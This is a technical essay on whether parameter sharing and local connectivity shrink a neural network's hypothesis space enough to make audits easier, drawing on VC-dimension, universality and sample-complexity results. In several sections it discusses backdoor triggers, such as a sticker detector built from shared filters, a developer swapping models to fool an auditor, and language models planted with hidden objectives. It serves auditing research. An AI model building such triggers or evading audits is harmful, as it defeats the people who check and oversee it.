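# Do architectural constraints make neural networks easier to audit?

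## What is a hypothesis space, and what does an audit look for?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, and computes an output, such as a label or a next word. Most of the parameters are weights, each of which multiplies a value as it passes from one unit of the network to another. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. It does not change the architecture, which specifies how many layers there are, which units feed which, and which connections must have the same weight. The architecture therefore determines which functions the network could compute with some setting of its parameters. This set of functions is the hypothesis space, and it is fixed before training begins.

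An auditor has to decide whether to trust a trained network, so they want to know which function it has learned, or at least whether that function is a bad one. A smaller hypothesis space might make this easier, and two common restrictions shrink the space. Parameter sharing uses the same weight in many places, and local connectivity limits each unit's input to a small neighbourhood of the layer below.

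### Settings and functions

A network computes a function f(θ, x), where θ is all its parameters together and x is the input. Counting the possible settings of θ overstates the size of the hypothesis space, because different settings can compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the ways this happens. The simplest is to swap two units in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) along with their incoming and outgoing weights, which changes θ but not the function. A layer of 10 hidden units has 10! = 3,628,800 such orderings. In networks built on the ReLU, a common unit that passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged.

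Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, worked out how much these duplicates matter. They used the covering number, which is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the space lies within a distance ε of one of them. For a network with S parameters, H hidden units that allow rescaling and G possible reorderings, the covering number is at most a constant times ε^−(S−H) / G. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters and 3! = 6 reorderings, so its bound is a constant times ε^−10 / 6. Halving ε multiplies this bound by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, whereas using the raw parameter count would give 2¹³ = 8,192.

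In a large network the correction is small, because it removes one parameter per hidden unit and a unit may have thousands of incoming weights. Some parameter settings can have extra duplicates, but *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that a part of the parameter space with positive volume has no extra ones. So a large parameter count overstates the size of the hypothesis space, but the space is usually still large.

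### Three ways to wire a layer

Suppose a layer takes a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels and produces another grid of 32 by 32 values. We ignore biases (constants that a unit adds to its input) and effects at the borders.

In a fully connected layer, every output unit receives all 1,024 pixels, each through its own weight. In a locally connected layer, each output unit receives only the 3 by 3 window of pixels around its position, through its own nine weights. A convolutional layer uses the same windows but applies the same nine weights to all of them.

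| Layer | Weights, 32 by 32 image | Weights, 64 by 64 image | Weights, n by n image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1,048,576 | 16,777,216 | n⁴ |
| Locally connected | 9,216 | 36,864 | 9n² |
| Convolutional | 9 | 9 | 9 |

*Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) points out that the corresponding sets of functions are nested. A fully connected layer can imitate a locally connected one by setting the weights of distant pixels to zero, and a locally connected layer can imitate a convolutional one by using the same weights in every window. Neither imitation works in reverse. The drop in parameters is less steep across a whole network, because convolutional networks often end in fully connected layers. Neyshabur's deep network, with eight convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, had 1.45 million parameters, compared with 3.42 million for its locally connected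 counterpart and 256 million for the fully connected one.

Local connectivity limits a unit's receptive field, the part of the input that can affect it. The receptive field is 3 by 3 pixels after one layer of 3 by 3 windows and 5 by 5 after two, and it keeps growing with depth, so a deep enough stack can still cover the whole image. Parameter sharing makes a layer equivariant, meaning that shifting the input by a few pixels shifts the output by the same amount. A locally connected layer without parameter sharing lacks this property and can treat different parts of an image differently, so the survey *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) recommends such layers where position matters.

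### Sharing across time, position and depth

A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and applies the same function at each step. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) describes this reuse of a function across time as the counterpart of what convolution does across space.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, share weights across token positions (a token is a word or a piece of one). In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the design, each layer has a small fully connected network that processes every position separately with the same weights. Each layer has its own weights. With 512 values per token and 2,048 hidden units, the sizes given in the paper, this network has about 2.1 million weights per layer, whether the text has ten tokens or a thousand. Transformers mostly lack local connectivity, because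 their attention step lets a position draw on positions far away.

Looped models also share weights across layers. *Universal Transformers* (2018) describes an early version that repeatedly applies the same function to revise its representation of every token. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) describes the tradeoff as extra computation in return for reuse of parameters. Each looped language model in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) has two ordinary layers at the start, two at the end, and a shared block in between that runs 2, 4 or 8 times. The computation is always 20 layers deep, but the models store only 12, 8 or 6 layers, so they have about 61, 41 or 31 percent of the parameters of a model without loops. An auditor who reads weights has fewer to read, but the chain of computation is as long as in the model without loops.

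### Hard and soft bias

Many functions fit any given set of examples. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner arrive at one of these functions rather than another that fits equally well. The bias is hard if the architecture excludes the alternative, and soft if training makes it less likely.

Wilson (2025) explains in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that convolution can be imposed as either a hard or a soft constraint. The hard version takes a fully connected network, removes the distant weights and forces the rest to be the same across positions. The soft version keeps every weight but adds a training penalty for weights that a convolutional network would not have and for differences between weights that it would share. The trained network may end up very close to a convolutional one, but it can still differ if that fits the data better.

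Hard bias can greatly help learning. After 400 passes through CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Neyshabur's fully connected network classified 64.8 percent of test images correctly, compared with 86.1 percent for the locally connected network and 88.8 percent for the convolutional one. Wilson nevertheless thinks restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, because real data may obey a symmetry only roughly and a soft preference can provide most of the benefit. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate about language learning, claims that the inductive biases of existing large networks depend less on the hard limits of their hypothesis space than on the soft constraints inside it. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) notes that most modern training combines several soft biases.

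These are arguments about learning, and an auditor may well rank hard constraints and soft preferences differently. Nobody needs to test whether a convolutional layer treats the top left corner specially, because it can't. A soft preference only makes special treatment unlikely, so the auditor needs evidence of how unlikely it is. However, a guarantee for one layer may not hold for the whole network. Wilson cites a finding that trained vision transformers can be more shift-equivariant than convolutional networks, whose equivariance suffers from aliasing (errors from sampling a signal too coarsely).

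### What the auditor looks for

A behavioural audit uses only a system's inputs and outputs, which is usually called black-box access. A mechanistic audit uses the system's weights and internal activations (the values its units take while the network processes an input), which is usually called white-box access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have black-box access at the very least, since AI systems are easy to query repeatedly and the answers are evidence about the specific system being audited. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is not enough, in large part because there are far too many possible inputs to test. Even if every pixel is either black or white, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) possible 32 by 32 images. The auditor can test only a sample and has to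 assume that the system behaves similarly on the rest.

A hidden behaviour defeats this assumption because it appears only on inputs the auditor is unlikely to test. The input, or feature of an input, that sets it off is called the trigger. For example, a network might read road signs correctly unless a certain small sticker is on the sign. Security researchers call the behaviour a backdoor if somebody planted it, but it may also have arisen in training without anyone intending it. Researchers have also planted hidden objectives in language models to see whether auditors could find them. Casper and colleagues list backdoors among the failures that black-box methods do not reliably detect.

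The room a hypothesis space leaves for exceptions of this kind depends on its capacity, meaning how many arbitrary labellings of data it can fit. For functions that output yes or no, one standard measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the hypothesis space can label in every possible way. For example, a threshold on a line outputs yes for every number above some cut-off. Thresholds can give a single number either label, but none can label the smaller of two numbers yes and the larger no, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals, which output yes between two cut-offs, can label two numbers in every possible way but can't produce the pattern yes, no, yes on three, so their VC dimension is 2.

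The last term, version space, means the set of functions in the hypothesis space that agree with every answer the auditor has seen. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) uses it to describe an audit of a company that may cheat. The company declares its hypothesis space and answers the auditor's queries. It may then swap its model for any other in the version space. The auditor therefore has to choose queries so that all the functions left in the version space would get nearly the same verdict.

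There are only 1,001 different thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. An auditor can identify the right one with ten questions by repeatedly asking about the middle of the remaining range, since each answer rules out about half of the remaining functions. If the hypothesis space instead contains every possible labelling, the auditor can't infer the label of 501 from the label of 500, and has to ask about all 1,000 numbers.

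### The hopeful argument

Wilson describes, and then argues against, the view that a smaller hypothesis space helps a learner because there are fewer solutions to "rule out", which makes each new data point more useful. An auditor's queries rule out possible functions just as a learner's data does, so a smaller space should also leave an auditor with fewer functions to exclude.

This is exactly right in simple cases. Suppose an auditor can feed any image into the three layers above, with nothing added, and read all 1,024 outputs. The convolutional layer takes one query, an image that is zero everywhere except at a single pixel, because the layer's nine weights then appear in the output around that pixel. The locally connected layer takes nine images, each with a grid of bright pixels spaced three apart, and the fully connected layer takes 1,024. After the single query to the convolutional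 layer, the auditor knows how it responds to every possible image, so no behaviour can remain hidden. This conclusion depends on the wiring, so the auditor has to trust the description of the architecture but not the training data or the developer's intentions. A mechanistic audit is also easier, because the convolutional layer has nine weights to read and the fully connected layer has a million.

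Real networks stack many layers with nonlinear steps such as the ReLU between them, and there the argument could fail in three places.

The space may still be vast. A model with n parameters of b bits each takes nb bits to write down, so it has 2^(nb) possible settings. Neyshabur's convolutional network, small by present standards, has about 2^(23 million) at 16 bits per parameter. Even without duplicates, there are far too many for anyone to work through. Universality theorems also show that some constrained architectures, if large enough, can approximate any function that respects their constraint.

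Even if a small set of queries would be enough to settle an audit, finding it may be intractable. Halving works for thresholds because the middle of the surviving range is obvious. With a neural network, the auditor would have to find an input on which the surviving functions disagree, without being able to list those functions. Godinot and colleagues cite a proof by Yan and Zhang that the smallest sufficient number of queries is, in general, hard even to approximate.

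The functions that remain may include the harmful ones. Local windows and shared weights suit photographs because nearby pixels are related and the same kinds of detail appear all over an image. These reasons are unrelated to safety, and a trigger can have the same structure. If pixels are either black or white, nine weights, a bias and a ReLU are enough for a unit that outputs zero unless its window contains one particular 3 by 3 pattern, and parameter sharing makes the layer respond to that pattern wherever it appears. Going from a million weights to nine removes an enormous number of functions but still allows a detector for a small sticker.

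## Which functions do parameter sharing and local connectivity rule out?

The weight counts for the three image layers give only a rough idea of how many functions each constraint removes, but in a small enough example we can count the functions themselves. Our example is the set of all maps from one ring of 16 sites to another, where each site holds a bit (0 or 1). A ring has no borders, so every site has two neighbours, and shifting the input just rotates it.

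### A ring of 16 bits

There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible input rings. An unrestricted map can assign any of the 65,536 output rings to each of them, so there are 65,536^65,536 = 2^(16 × 65,536) = 2^1,048,576 maps. The exponent is the number of bits in a table that lists the map's output for every input. (It equals the number of weights in the fully connected image layer only by coincidence.)

If all sites share one rule, which may use the whole ring as it appears from each site, the map is shift-equivariant, and its output at site 1 determines its output everywhere else. To find the output at site 5, we can rotate the ring until site 5's bit is at site 1 and read the output there. Petersen and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Equivalence of approximation by convolutional neural networks and fully-connected networks*, use the same step to prove that two equivariant maps with the same first output are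 identical. The table therefore needs one bit per input instead of 16. Every such table gives an equivariant map, so there are 2^65,536 equivariant maps.

Suppose connectivity is local but parameters are not shared, and each site's output depends only on its own bit and those of its two neighbours. Three bits can take 2³ = 8 values, so a site's rule is a table of 8 bits and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each of the 16 sites can have any of these rules, which gives 256¹⁶ = 2^128 maps. If all the sites must also share one rule, only 256 maps remain, known as the elementary cellular automata.

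| Constraint | Bits to specify a map, 16 sites | 32 sites | n sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048,576 | 137,438,953,472 | n × 2ⁿ |
| One shared rule | 65,536 | 4,294,967,296 | 2ⁿ |
| Windows of three | 128 | 256 | 8n |
| Both | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Sharing divides the exponent by 16, the number of sites, while locality divides it by 8,192. With 32 sites, the factors are 32 and about 537 million. Sharing rules out nearly all maps, since only one in 2^983,040 is equivariant in the 16-site case, but it leaves far too many to search. Locality reduces the number to a manageable level, and with both constraints an auditor needs very few queries to identify the map.

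In the image layers, by contrast, sharing cut the number of weights more than locality did, by a factor of 1,024 compared with about 114. Those layers are linear before the ReLU, so a rule needs one weight for each input it uses. An arbitrary rule needs a table entry for each combination of inputs, and each extra bit doubles the number of combinations. Locality therefore removes more when the rules inside the windows can be complicated.

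Results on training also suggest that locality can account for most of a convolutional network's advantage. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) studied functions of n bits that depend on only k consecutive ones, with k around the logarithm of n. They proved that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the error, can learn these functions with a convolutional network of moderate size. The core of the proof doesn't use parameter sharing, so a locally connected network does just as well. With a fully connected network, gradient descent fails on some of these functions unless the network is enormous. However, the relevant bits are always in the same place in this task, so sharing can't help much. In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues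 (2024) studied a task where the signal moves between patches of an image. There, sharing and locality each reduced the number of training examples needed by a factor of roughly the number of patches, provided the patches were large.

### What happens when layers are stacked

The count of 256 applies to a single layer. If we stack L layers with windows of three, each output depends on up to 2L + 1 input sites. Seven layers cover 15 sites, and eight cover the whole ring.

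Even with a wide receptive field, a network cannot compute every equivariant map if each site passes only one bit between layers. Each layer is then one of the 256 shared rules, so eight layers give at most 256⁸ = 2^64 maps, a tiny fraction of the 2^65,536 equivariant maps.

Real convolutional networks avoid this bottleneck by giving each position many values, called channels. Suppose each site on the ring can hold several bits between layers. In the first layer, every site stores its own bit and those of its two neighbours. In the second, it collects the bits its neighbours stored, which gives it a window of five sites, and after seven layers the window covers 15. The eighth layer can then use the entire ring, as it appears from each site, and apply any table of 65,536 bits to it. The result is equivariant because every site uses the same rules, so eight layers with enough channels can compute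 all 2^65,536 equivariant maps.

Local connectivity ruled out the most functions, but adding depth and channels brings them back. Only the factor of 16 from parameter sharing remains. This weakens the argument that architectural constraints make networks easier to audit, although a network of fixed size still can't compute every function. To represent every equivariant map on 16 sites, a network needs at least 65,536 bits of parameters, or 4,096 parameters of 16 bits each. The minimum rises to about 268 million parameters for 32 sites and more than 10¹⁸ for 64.

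### The universality theorems

Similar results hold for networks that work with real numbers. A family of networks is universal for a class of functions if, for every function in the class and every margin of error, some network in the family comes within that margin of the function. The classical theorem is that fully connected networks with one hidden layer, which can be as wide as necessary, are universal for continuous functions on bounded regions if the activation function (the nonlinear step, such as the ReLU) is continuous and not a polynomial.

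Petersen and Voigtlaender extended this to convolutional networks on a grid that wraps around like the ring. They start with a fully connected network that computes the desired output at the first position, then run a copy of it at every position, shifting the input to match. Because the copies have the same weights, together they form a convolutional network. Its first layer has filters (the shared sets of weights) as wide as the whole input, and the network needs at most twice as many weights as the original. Parameter sharing therefore restricts a network to functions with the symmetry, but otherwise barely reduces its expressive power.

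The small filters used in practice do not rule out any further functions if the network can be arbitrarily deep. Lin, Shen and Li (2022), in *On the Universal Approximation Property of Deep Fully Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that filters of width two are then enough, with as few as two channels per layer. One channel is enough in a residual network, where each layer adds its output to its input. They also proved that filters of width one are not enough, and neither is a single channel without the residual connection. Their theorem bounds an average error over inputs, so a network that meets a given error bound may still be far off on a small set of inputs, which matters for questions about rare behaviour.

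Yarotsky (2018), in *Universal approximations of invariant maps by neural networks*, treats images as continuous signals on an unbounded plane and lets the pixel grid become ever finer and larger. In this limit, convolutional networks without pooling can approximate a map if and only if it is continuous and equivariant to translations. Pooling merges neighbouring values into one, for instance by averaging, and usually leaves a coarser grid. Yarotsky's networks with pooling and a fixed list of numbers as output can approximate any continuous map, whether or not it is symmetric under translation.

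Zhou (2018), in *Universality of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, also proves that deep convolutional networks can approximate all continuous functions with a single output. Applying several short filters in succession is equivalent to applying one long filter, just as multiplying several low-degree polynomials gives one of high degree. Every real polynomial factors into pieces of degree one and two, so every long filter splits into short ones. Zhou joins the weights of all the hidden units in a shallow fully connected network end to end into one long filter, then splits it into a stack of short filters. At certain positions in its final layer, the stack reproduces the hidden units, and a linear read-out with a separate weight for every position combines them. *Approximation Properties of Deep ReLU CNNs* (2021) gives a corresponding theorem for two-dimensional images and layers with many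 channels, again with a linear read-out over all positions.

*Universal Approximation Property of Fully Convolutional Neural Networks with Zero Padding* (Hwang and Kang, 2022) shows that zero padding is enough for convolutional networks to approximate any continuous map between inputs and outputs of the same shape, without the read-out. Zero padding, which is common in practice, supplies zeros where a window extends past the border.

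| Theorem | Functions covered | Filters and channels | Depth | Borders | Pooling or read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen and Voigtlaender | Continuous, shift-equivariant | Filters up to the whole input; unlimited channels | Any fixed depth from 2 | Wrap around | None |
| Lin and colleagues | Shift-invariant; a version covers equivariant maps | Width 2 or more; 2 channels, or 1 if residual | Unlimited | Wrap around | Final sum, maximum or similar for invariant functions |
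| Yarotsky, without pooling | Continuous, translation-equivariant | Any fixed small window; unlimited channels | Unlimited | Input grid larger than output grid | None |
| Zhou | All continuous, one output | s + 1 weights, with s from 2 to the input length; each layer is s values longer | Unlimited | Zeros beyond the ends | No pooling; linear read-out |
| Hwang and Kang | All continuous, input and output of the same shape | Width 3; unlimited channels | d − 1 layers for a row of d ≥ 4 values | Zero padding | None |

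Hwang and Kang also show that a fixed number of channels suffices if the depth is unlimited. For one input channel and one output channel, four are enough.

These theorems prove that a suitable network exists, but it may have to be impractically large. For functions of a given smoothness β, Petersen and Voigtlaender bound the number of weights by a constant times ε^(−N/β), where ε is the permitted error and N is the number of input values. With 1,024 pixels and β = 2, halving the error multiplies this bound by 2^512. They note that, under a technical condition on the weights, this growth rate is close to the best possible for the class of functions with that smoothness as a whole.

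Deep convolutional networks can approximate some functions much more efficiently than others. The survey *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) reports work by Zhou and collaborators showing that these networks approximate ridge functions, which depend on the input only through one weighted sum, about as efficiently as functions of a single variable. A unit that responds when an image matches a template closely enough computes a ridge function, so these networks can approximate a simple trigger detector efficiently.

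### What no amount of width can restore

A strictly equivariant network of any size can't compute a function that breaks its symmetry. For example, a shift-invariant network gives the same output for an image and a shifted copy of it. If the correct outputs are 1 for the image and 0 for the copy, the network will be off by at least a half on one of them, no matter how much data it is trained on.

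The same argument applies to information from outside the receptive field. With seven layers of width three, each output on the ring depends on 15 sites. If the task is to report whether the number of ones in the ring is odd, flipping the bit at the sixteenth site changes the right answer but not the network's output, so the network is wrong on exactly half of all inputs at every site. Adding an eighth layer helps, but adding channels does not. In a row of d values, the first output can depend on the last input only after d − 1 layers of width three, which explains the minimum depth in Hwang and Kang's theorem. The receptive field is therefore guaranteed to stay bounded only while the depth is fixed. Some designers of image classifiers deliberately keep the receptive field small to make decisions easier to trace.

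### Graph networks exclude more

Graph networks apply sharing and locality to data that has no grid, such as molecules, where atoms are nodes and bonds are links. In the common design, called message passing, each node holds a value. In every round, each node updates its value by combining it with its neighbours' values, using a function that all nodes share. After L rounds, a node's value can depend only on nodes up to L links away. The built-in symmetry is that renumbering the nodes does not change the value each one ends up with.

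On the ring, a deep and wide enough network could compute every function that respected the symmetry, but this isn't true of message passing on graphs. For example, suppose one graph is a ring of six nodes, another is two separate triangles, and all nodes start with the same value. Every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbours, so in each round every node combines its value with two more copies of it, and all nodes end up with the same new value. After any number of rounds, the six values from the ring are identical to the six values from the triangles, so no read-out can distinguish the graphs. Message passing therefore can't determine whether the graph is connected in this case, even though connectedness respects the symmetry because it doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered.

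The same problem can arise with real molecules. Decalin consists of two six-membered carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl of two five-membered rings joined by a bond. Each has ten carbon atoms, and we can pair every atom in one molecule with an atom in the other so that their surroundings match at every step as we trace the bonds outward. A message-passing network that receives only the types of atoms and bonds must therefore give both molecules the same output. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2019) proved more generally, in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, that such networks can distinguish only those graphs that the Weisfeiler-Leman test distinguishes. This test is an older procedure that repeatedly relabels each node according to its neighbours' labels.

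This gives an auditor an unusually strong guarantee that no hidden behaviour can appear for decalin but not for bicyclopentyl. However, a chemist may well need to distinguish the two. Designers can make that possible by giving every node a unique identifier, but doing so removes the guarantee.

### Borders and position encodings

Zero padding can similarly give convolutional networks information about position, often without anyone intending it. If a channel holds 1 at every site in a zero-padded row, a filter with weights 1, 1, 1 gives 3 at every interior site but 2 at the two ends, where one input is a padding zero. Subtracting 3 leaves −1 at the ends and 0 everywhere else, which marks the borders. Each further layer can move a mark one site inwards. Later units can combine the marks with other values to apply a rule only at a chosen site, even though every filter has the same weights everywhere.

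Hwang and Kang's proof relies on this mechanism. If we cut the ring of 16 bits open into a row with zero padding, 15 layers with filters of width three and enough channels can approximate any of the 2^1,048,576 maps as closely as we like. Sharing also no longer reduces the exponent by a factor of 16.

An auditor can work out from the architecture alone which outputs padding can influence. With L layers with filters of width three, only outputs within L sites of the border can be affected. In a stack of eight 3 by 3 layers on a 32 by 32 image, the central 16 by 16 block of outputs still follows one shared rule, but with 16 layers no such block remains.

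Pooling also weakens the symmetry. Yarotsky points out that a network that pools with a stride of m (it keeps one position in every m) is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of m. An image network that halves its grid four times is therefore equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 16 pixels. On a 32 by 32 image that wraps around, only four of the 1,024 possible shifts meet that condition.

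Transformers start with a larger symmetry, but usually lose it when position information is added to the input. In a layer without information about order, each token's new value depends on its own content and on the unordered collection of all the tokens, so rearranging the tokens rearranges the outputs in the same way. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) proved in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* that such transformers can approximate any continuous function with this symmetry, for fixed-length sequences and inputs in a bounded region. Each layer needs only two attention heads of size one (parallel units that gather information from other tokens) and four hidden units per token, but the number of layers may have to grow enormously. As in Lin and colleagues' theorem, the error is averaged over inputs.

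Position encodings remove the symmetry requirement, and the theorem then covers all continuous functions on sequences of that length. A position encoding is a set of numbers, different for each position, that the model adds to each token at the start. It does the same job as the marks that spread from a border. A hidden unit can respond to the encoding of position 500 and be active only there, even though all positions share its weights. Many language models also let each token draw only on earlier ones, which breaks the symmetry even without position encodings. Parameter sharing still reduces the number of weights in these models, but it no longer guarantees that they treat positions alike.

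### What this means for triggers

A strictly equivariant map can contain a hidden behaviour. Consider a map on the ring that copies every input unchanged, except for one 16-bit pattern, whose bits it inverts. Equivariance forces the map to invert every rotation of that pattern too, so the exception covers up to 16 of the 65,536 inputs, or 0.02 percent, compared with one input if there were no sharing. If the pattern is all ones, its rotations are identical and the exception covers only one input even with sharing.

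Windows of three have a much larger effect. The rarest exception a shared rule can make applies to just one of the eight possible windows. For example, a rule might copy the middle bit except when the window is 1, 0, 1. That window occurs in 57,446 of the 65,536 rings, so a random test has an 88 percent chance of triggering the exception. But this result depends on each site holding only one bit. A 3 by 3 window of pixels with 256 shades of grey can take 256⁹ = 2⁷² values, or about 5 × 10²¹, and random images will almost never trigger a unit that reacts to only one of them. A bounded receptive field therefore limits the area a unit can respond to but still allows very rare triggers.

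In an equivariant network, shifting the whole image shifts the response with it. Moving only a sticker gives the network a different input, and it may respond differently, for instance because the sticker is now farther from a road sign. Equivariance alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a sticker that works in one corner of an image will work everywhere. A small receptive field adds a guarantee for individual units. If a unit's window contains only the sticker and its immediate surroundings, the unit gives the same response wherever they appear, regardless of the rest of the scene.

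The final layers can combine responses from different windows. Suppose a classifier adds up a score from every window and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Two small patches that are far apart can push the total over the threshold together even if neither does so alone, so a trigger can extend beyond any one receptive field. But if each patch is enough on its own, and no window contains parts of both, then the two together must also give yes. This design therefore cannot have a trigger that works only when exactly one of the patches is present.

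A trigger can also be confined to one place if the read-out has separate weights for different positions. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's convolutional network shares its first-layer filters but has such a read-out. Their proof sets the read-out weights to zero everywhere except at one position, and with enough filters the network can then compute any function of the k bits there. They used this construction to show that such networks learn local patterns well, but it can also produce a sticker detector that works only in the top left corner. The fully connected layers at the end of many image classifiers allow this too. An auditor therefore has to check the padding, the strides and the final layers before assuming that the result of testing a suspected sticker in one position holds everywhere.

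## How much room is left for arbitrary behaviour in a constrained network?

The universality theorems apply to networks that can grow as large as the function requires, but an auditor examines a network of fixed size. If its parameters take up P bits, the architecture can compute at most 2^P functions, one for each setting of the parameters. Its VC dimension is therefore at most P, because labelling d inputs in every possible way takes 2^d different functions.

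At 16 bits per parameter, this ceiling is about 4.1 billion for Neyshabur's fully connected network, 55 million for the locally connected one and 23 million for the convolutional one. Locality lowers it by a factor of 75, and weight sharing by a further factor of 2.4. If a network's VC dimension is d, there is some set of d inputs for which an auditor who knows the answers to any d − 1 still can't rule out any answer to the last. A network's VC dimension may be far below its ceiling.

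### Weights, layers and positions

Learning theorists usually treat weights as real numbers with unlimited precision. A network can then represent infinitely many functions, but its VC dimension is still finite. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) studied networks with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU. With W parameters and L layers, the largest possible VC dimension lies between c · WL log(W/L) and C · WL log W, for constants c and C. Unless there are nearly as many layers as parameters, the two bounds agree up to a constant factor.

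The proof of the lower bound shows why depth matters even when the number of weights stays the same. We take n weights and write m labels into each as its binary digits. Each input specifies one weight and one digit. The first layer selects the weight, later layers extract its digits one at a time, and the network outputs the specified digit. More layers can extract more digits, so a deeper network can read more labels from each weight. In the simplest version, the network has 3 + 5m layers and 2 + n + 32m parameters. With n = 1,000 and m = 10, a network with 53 layers and 1,322 parameters can label 10,000 inputs in every possible way.

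This is consistent with the storage ceiling. Ten thousand free labels need 10,000 bits, so the parameters must hold at least 7.6 bits each on average. If every weight has 16 bits, adding depth can't raise the VC dimension above 16W. The construction is effectively a lookup table that ordinary training is unlikely to find, but it still counts toward the VC dimension, which covers every possible setting of the parameters.

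These bounds are for networks in which every connection has its own weight. Sepliarskaia, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024), in *On the VC dimension of deep group convolutional neural networks*, proved that each reuse of a shared weight adds far less capacity than a separate weight would. They studied ReLU networks that share weights across shifts, rotations or other transformations and add up all the final outputs, with no fully connected layers. Let W be the number of weights, counting each shared weight once, let r be the number of positions, and let V be the largest VC dimension of fully connected networks with W weights and L layers. Up to constant factors, the largest VC dimension of the networks with sharing is between V + W log r and V + LW log r.

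A convolutional network has roughly the capacity of a fully connected network with the same number of stored weights, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of positions. For example, a network with three layers of 3 by 3 filters and 16 channels per layer, applied to a greyscale image, has 4,800 parameters. Sepliarskaia and colleagues' explicit upper bound on its capacity is about 596,000 for a 32 by 32 image and 656,000 for a 64 by 64 image, an increase of 10 percent for four times the pixels. Without weight sharing across positions, the parameter count would go from 4.9 million to 19.7 million. The bound is loose, and a stored network with 16-bit parameters has a tighter limit of 76,800 bits, the space its 4,800 parameters take up.

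Extra positions add a little capacity. When the filter is fixed in advance, *VC dimensions of group convolutional neural networks* (2022) gives an upper bound on the VC dimension that depends only on the number of positions. The bound is 23 for 1,024 positions and 26 for 4,096. Without a grid to limit the number of positions, capacity can be infinite. Sepliarskaia and colleagues cite a proof that two-layer networks with a continuous symmetry have infinite VC dimension.

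### How many examples each constraint saves

Capacity describes the worst case over all parameter settings. Sample complexity, the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error, is closer to what happens in training. If a constraint lowers that number, the size of the reduction measures how far the constraint narrows the search.

The comparison depends on the training algorithm. Lahoti and colleagues point out that a fully connected network can imitate a convolutional one, so a clever enough algorithm could make it do so without extra examples. The theorems on sample complexity therefore assume an algorithm like gradient descent from a random start, which treats all directions in the input space alike. If we rotated the input space so that every pixel was replaced by a mixture of all the pixels, a fully connected learner would do just as well as before. Nothing built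 into it specifies which pixels are neighbours, so it has to learn this from the data.

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, used this to prove a large gap in the number of examples the two kinds of network need. Their inputs are lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the label depends on whether the first or second half of the list has the larger sum of squares. The number of examples needed does not grow with the length of the list for a convolutional network, but grows with the square of the length for a fully connected one. Lahoti and colleagues trace the square to the way the two halves interact. In the hard cases, the halves are linked by an arbitrary d by d rotation, where d is the length of each half. Such a rotation has d(d − 1)/2 free numbers, and the fully connected learner has to treat all such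 rotations as equally plausible.

This result compares the convolutional network only with the fully connected one, so it doesn't show whether the benefit comes from locality or weight sharing. Locality gives the whole benefit in the task of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, where only a short run of bits is relevant. Their hard case is parity, whether the number of ones in the run is odd. With 1,024 bits and a run of ten, there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten bits, and a fully connected network whose random starting weights ignore the order of the bits has no bias toward the right ten. The expected squared gradient at the start shrinks in proportion as that number grows, so training makes almost no progress. A local network has only about a thousand windows that could contain the run, whether or not they share weights. The fully connected network's failure is computational. It can represent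 the parity function, and Lahoti and colleagues note that the proof gives no minimum number of examples.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also trained networks of many widths and depths on CIFAR-10. The convolutional networks were more accurate at every parameter count, so having fewer parameters can't fully explain their advantage.

Sharing can help only if the same thing may appear in different places, as the signal does in the task of Lahoti and colleagues. Each of their images consists of k patches of d values, all covered in noise. One patch, chosen at random, also contains a fixed pattern or its negative, and the label indicates which. A fully connected network needs k times as many examples to learn where the patches are, and k times as many again to learn the pattern separately in each patch. Locality removes the first factor of k, and sharing removes the second. For 16 patches of 256 values,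 ignoring constants, logarithms and the noise level, the fully connected network needs at least 65,536 examples, the locally connected one needs between 4,096 and 4,352, and 272 are enough for the convolutional one.

Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, replaced such bounds with an exact description of training, but in a simpler setting. A fixed network with a single filter produces the labels, and a second network learns to reproduce them, using each example only once. The inputs follow a bell curve and have very many features at each position. If the positions are uncorrelated, the locally connected learner goes through the same stages as the convolutional one but takes longer by a factor equal to the number of positions. This is because a shared filter learns from every position in each example, while a separate filter learns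 only from its own.

| Task | Fully connected | Locally connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
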